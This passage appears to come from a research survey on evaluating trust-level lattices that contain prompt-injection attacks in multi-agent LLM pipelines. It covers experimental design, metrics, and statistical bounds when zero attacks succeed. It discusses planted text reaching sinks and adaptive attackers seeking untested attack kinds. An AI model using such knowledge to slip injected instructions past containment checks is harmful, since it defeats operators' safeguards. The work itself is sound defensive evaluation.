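Each of these methods can test a single lattice. To find out whether a finer one is better, a tester would have to change only the lattice and keep the agents, tasks, sources, sinks and attacks the same. None of the studies described so far does this in a working multi-agent pipeline. The closest are PACT's comparison of four levels of precision, which covers separate tool calls, and Conflux's comparison of three ways to decide whose permission counts, which uses no language model. Comparing whole systems, such as CaMeL and FIDES, doesn't answer the question, because their planners and policies also differ.

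The earlier example with four sources and four sinks would be a reasonable start. Before the test, someone who isn't designing the lattices decides which sources may influence which sinks. The tester then runs the pipeline with four levels and with two. The rule for merging four levels into two needs care, since a poor one would make the two-level version look worse than necessary. A third version could use labels that name each source.

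A test that compares different numbers of trust levels has to keep the unit of labelling the same or vary it separately. Two levels on every argument might well do better than four levels on whole agents, but if a test changed both the number of levels and the unit at once, the result couldn't be attributed to either one. Testing two and four levels with both units takes four versions of the pipeline.

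The choice of tasks could decide the result in advance. If only the email's recipient needs protection, two levels and four make the same decisions, and the test will find no difference. If every task involves the stock forecast, four levels will perform much better than two. The tester should therefore choose tasks from records of real work before seeing any results, and report how many need more than two levels.

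Models also behave differently from run to run. The tester could record the actions that agents propose and apply each lattice to the same recordings, so that any difference in the results would come from the lattice. Live runs would still be necessary, because agents change their plans after a refusal.

The test should report four results:

| Result | What to count |
|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Attacks that reached a sink, and how many of those the sink accepted |
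| Lost tasks | Legitimate tasks that succeed without the checks but fail with them |
| Human approvals | Requests per completed task, and how often people approve an attack |
| Labelling errors | Labels that are too high and labels that are too low, separately |

A finer lattice may lose its advantage through labelling errors, because the software has more distinctions to get wrong. If a database entry is mistakenly labelled EXTERNAL, the error has no effect in a lattice that merges EXTERNAL with TOOL, but it could block the stock forecast in one with four levels. The tester should run every version twice, once with correct labels assigned by hand to see what the lattice could achieve, and once with the software's own labels to see what an operator would get.

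### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that none of 60 attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same independent probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So the true rate could still be almost one in 20. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 5%. It takes 299 attacks without a success to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

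Only trials that could have ended in harm can test containment. Of the 60 tasks Safin and colleagues used, 24 were unsafe. When they tested the policy check alone, it blocked all 24 unsafe actions, which gives an upper limit of 11.7% on the rate at which such actions get through. In their main experiment, they ran the same tasks three times. Treating the results as 72 independent trials would lower the limit to 4.1%, but a policy written in ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request, so the repeats add very little evidence. Wang's runs have a similar weakness because they used one type of task and a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable.

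The limit is weaker still when few attacks reach the check. If the models ignore 57 of the 60 attacks and the check stops the other three, the upper limit on the check's own failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Forcing the agents to obey the planted text, as Zhou and colleagues did, would let all 60 attacks test the check. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like those 60, and an adaptive attacker would look for attacks of a different kind.
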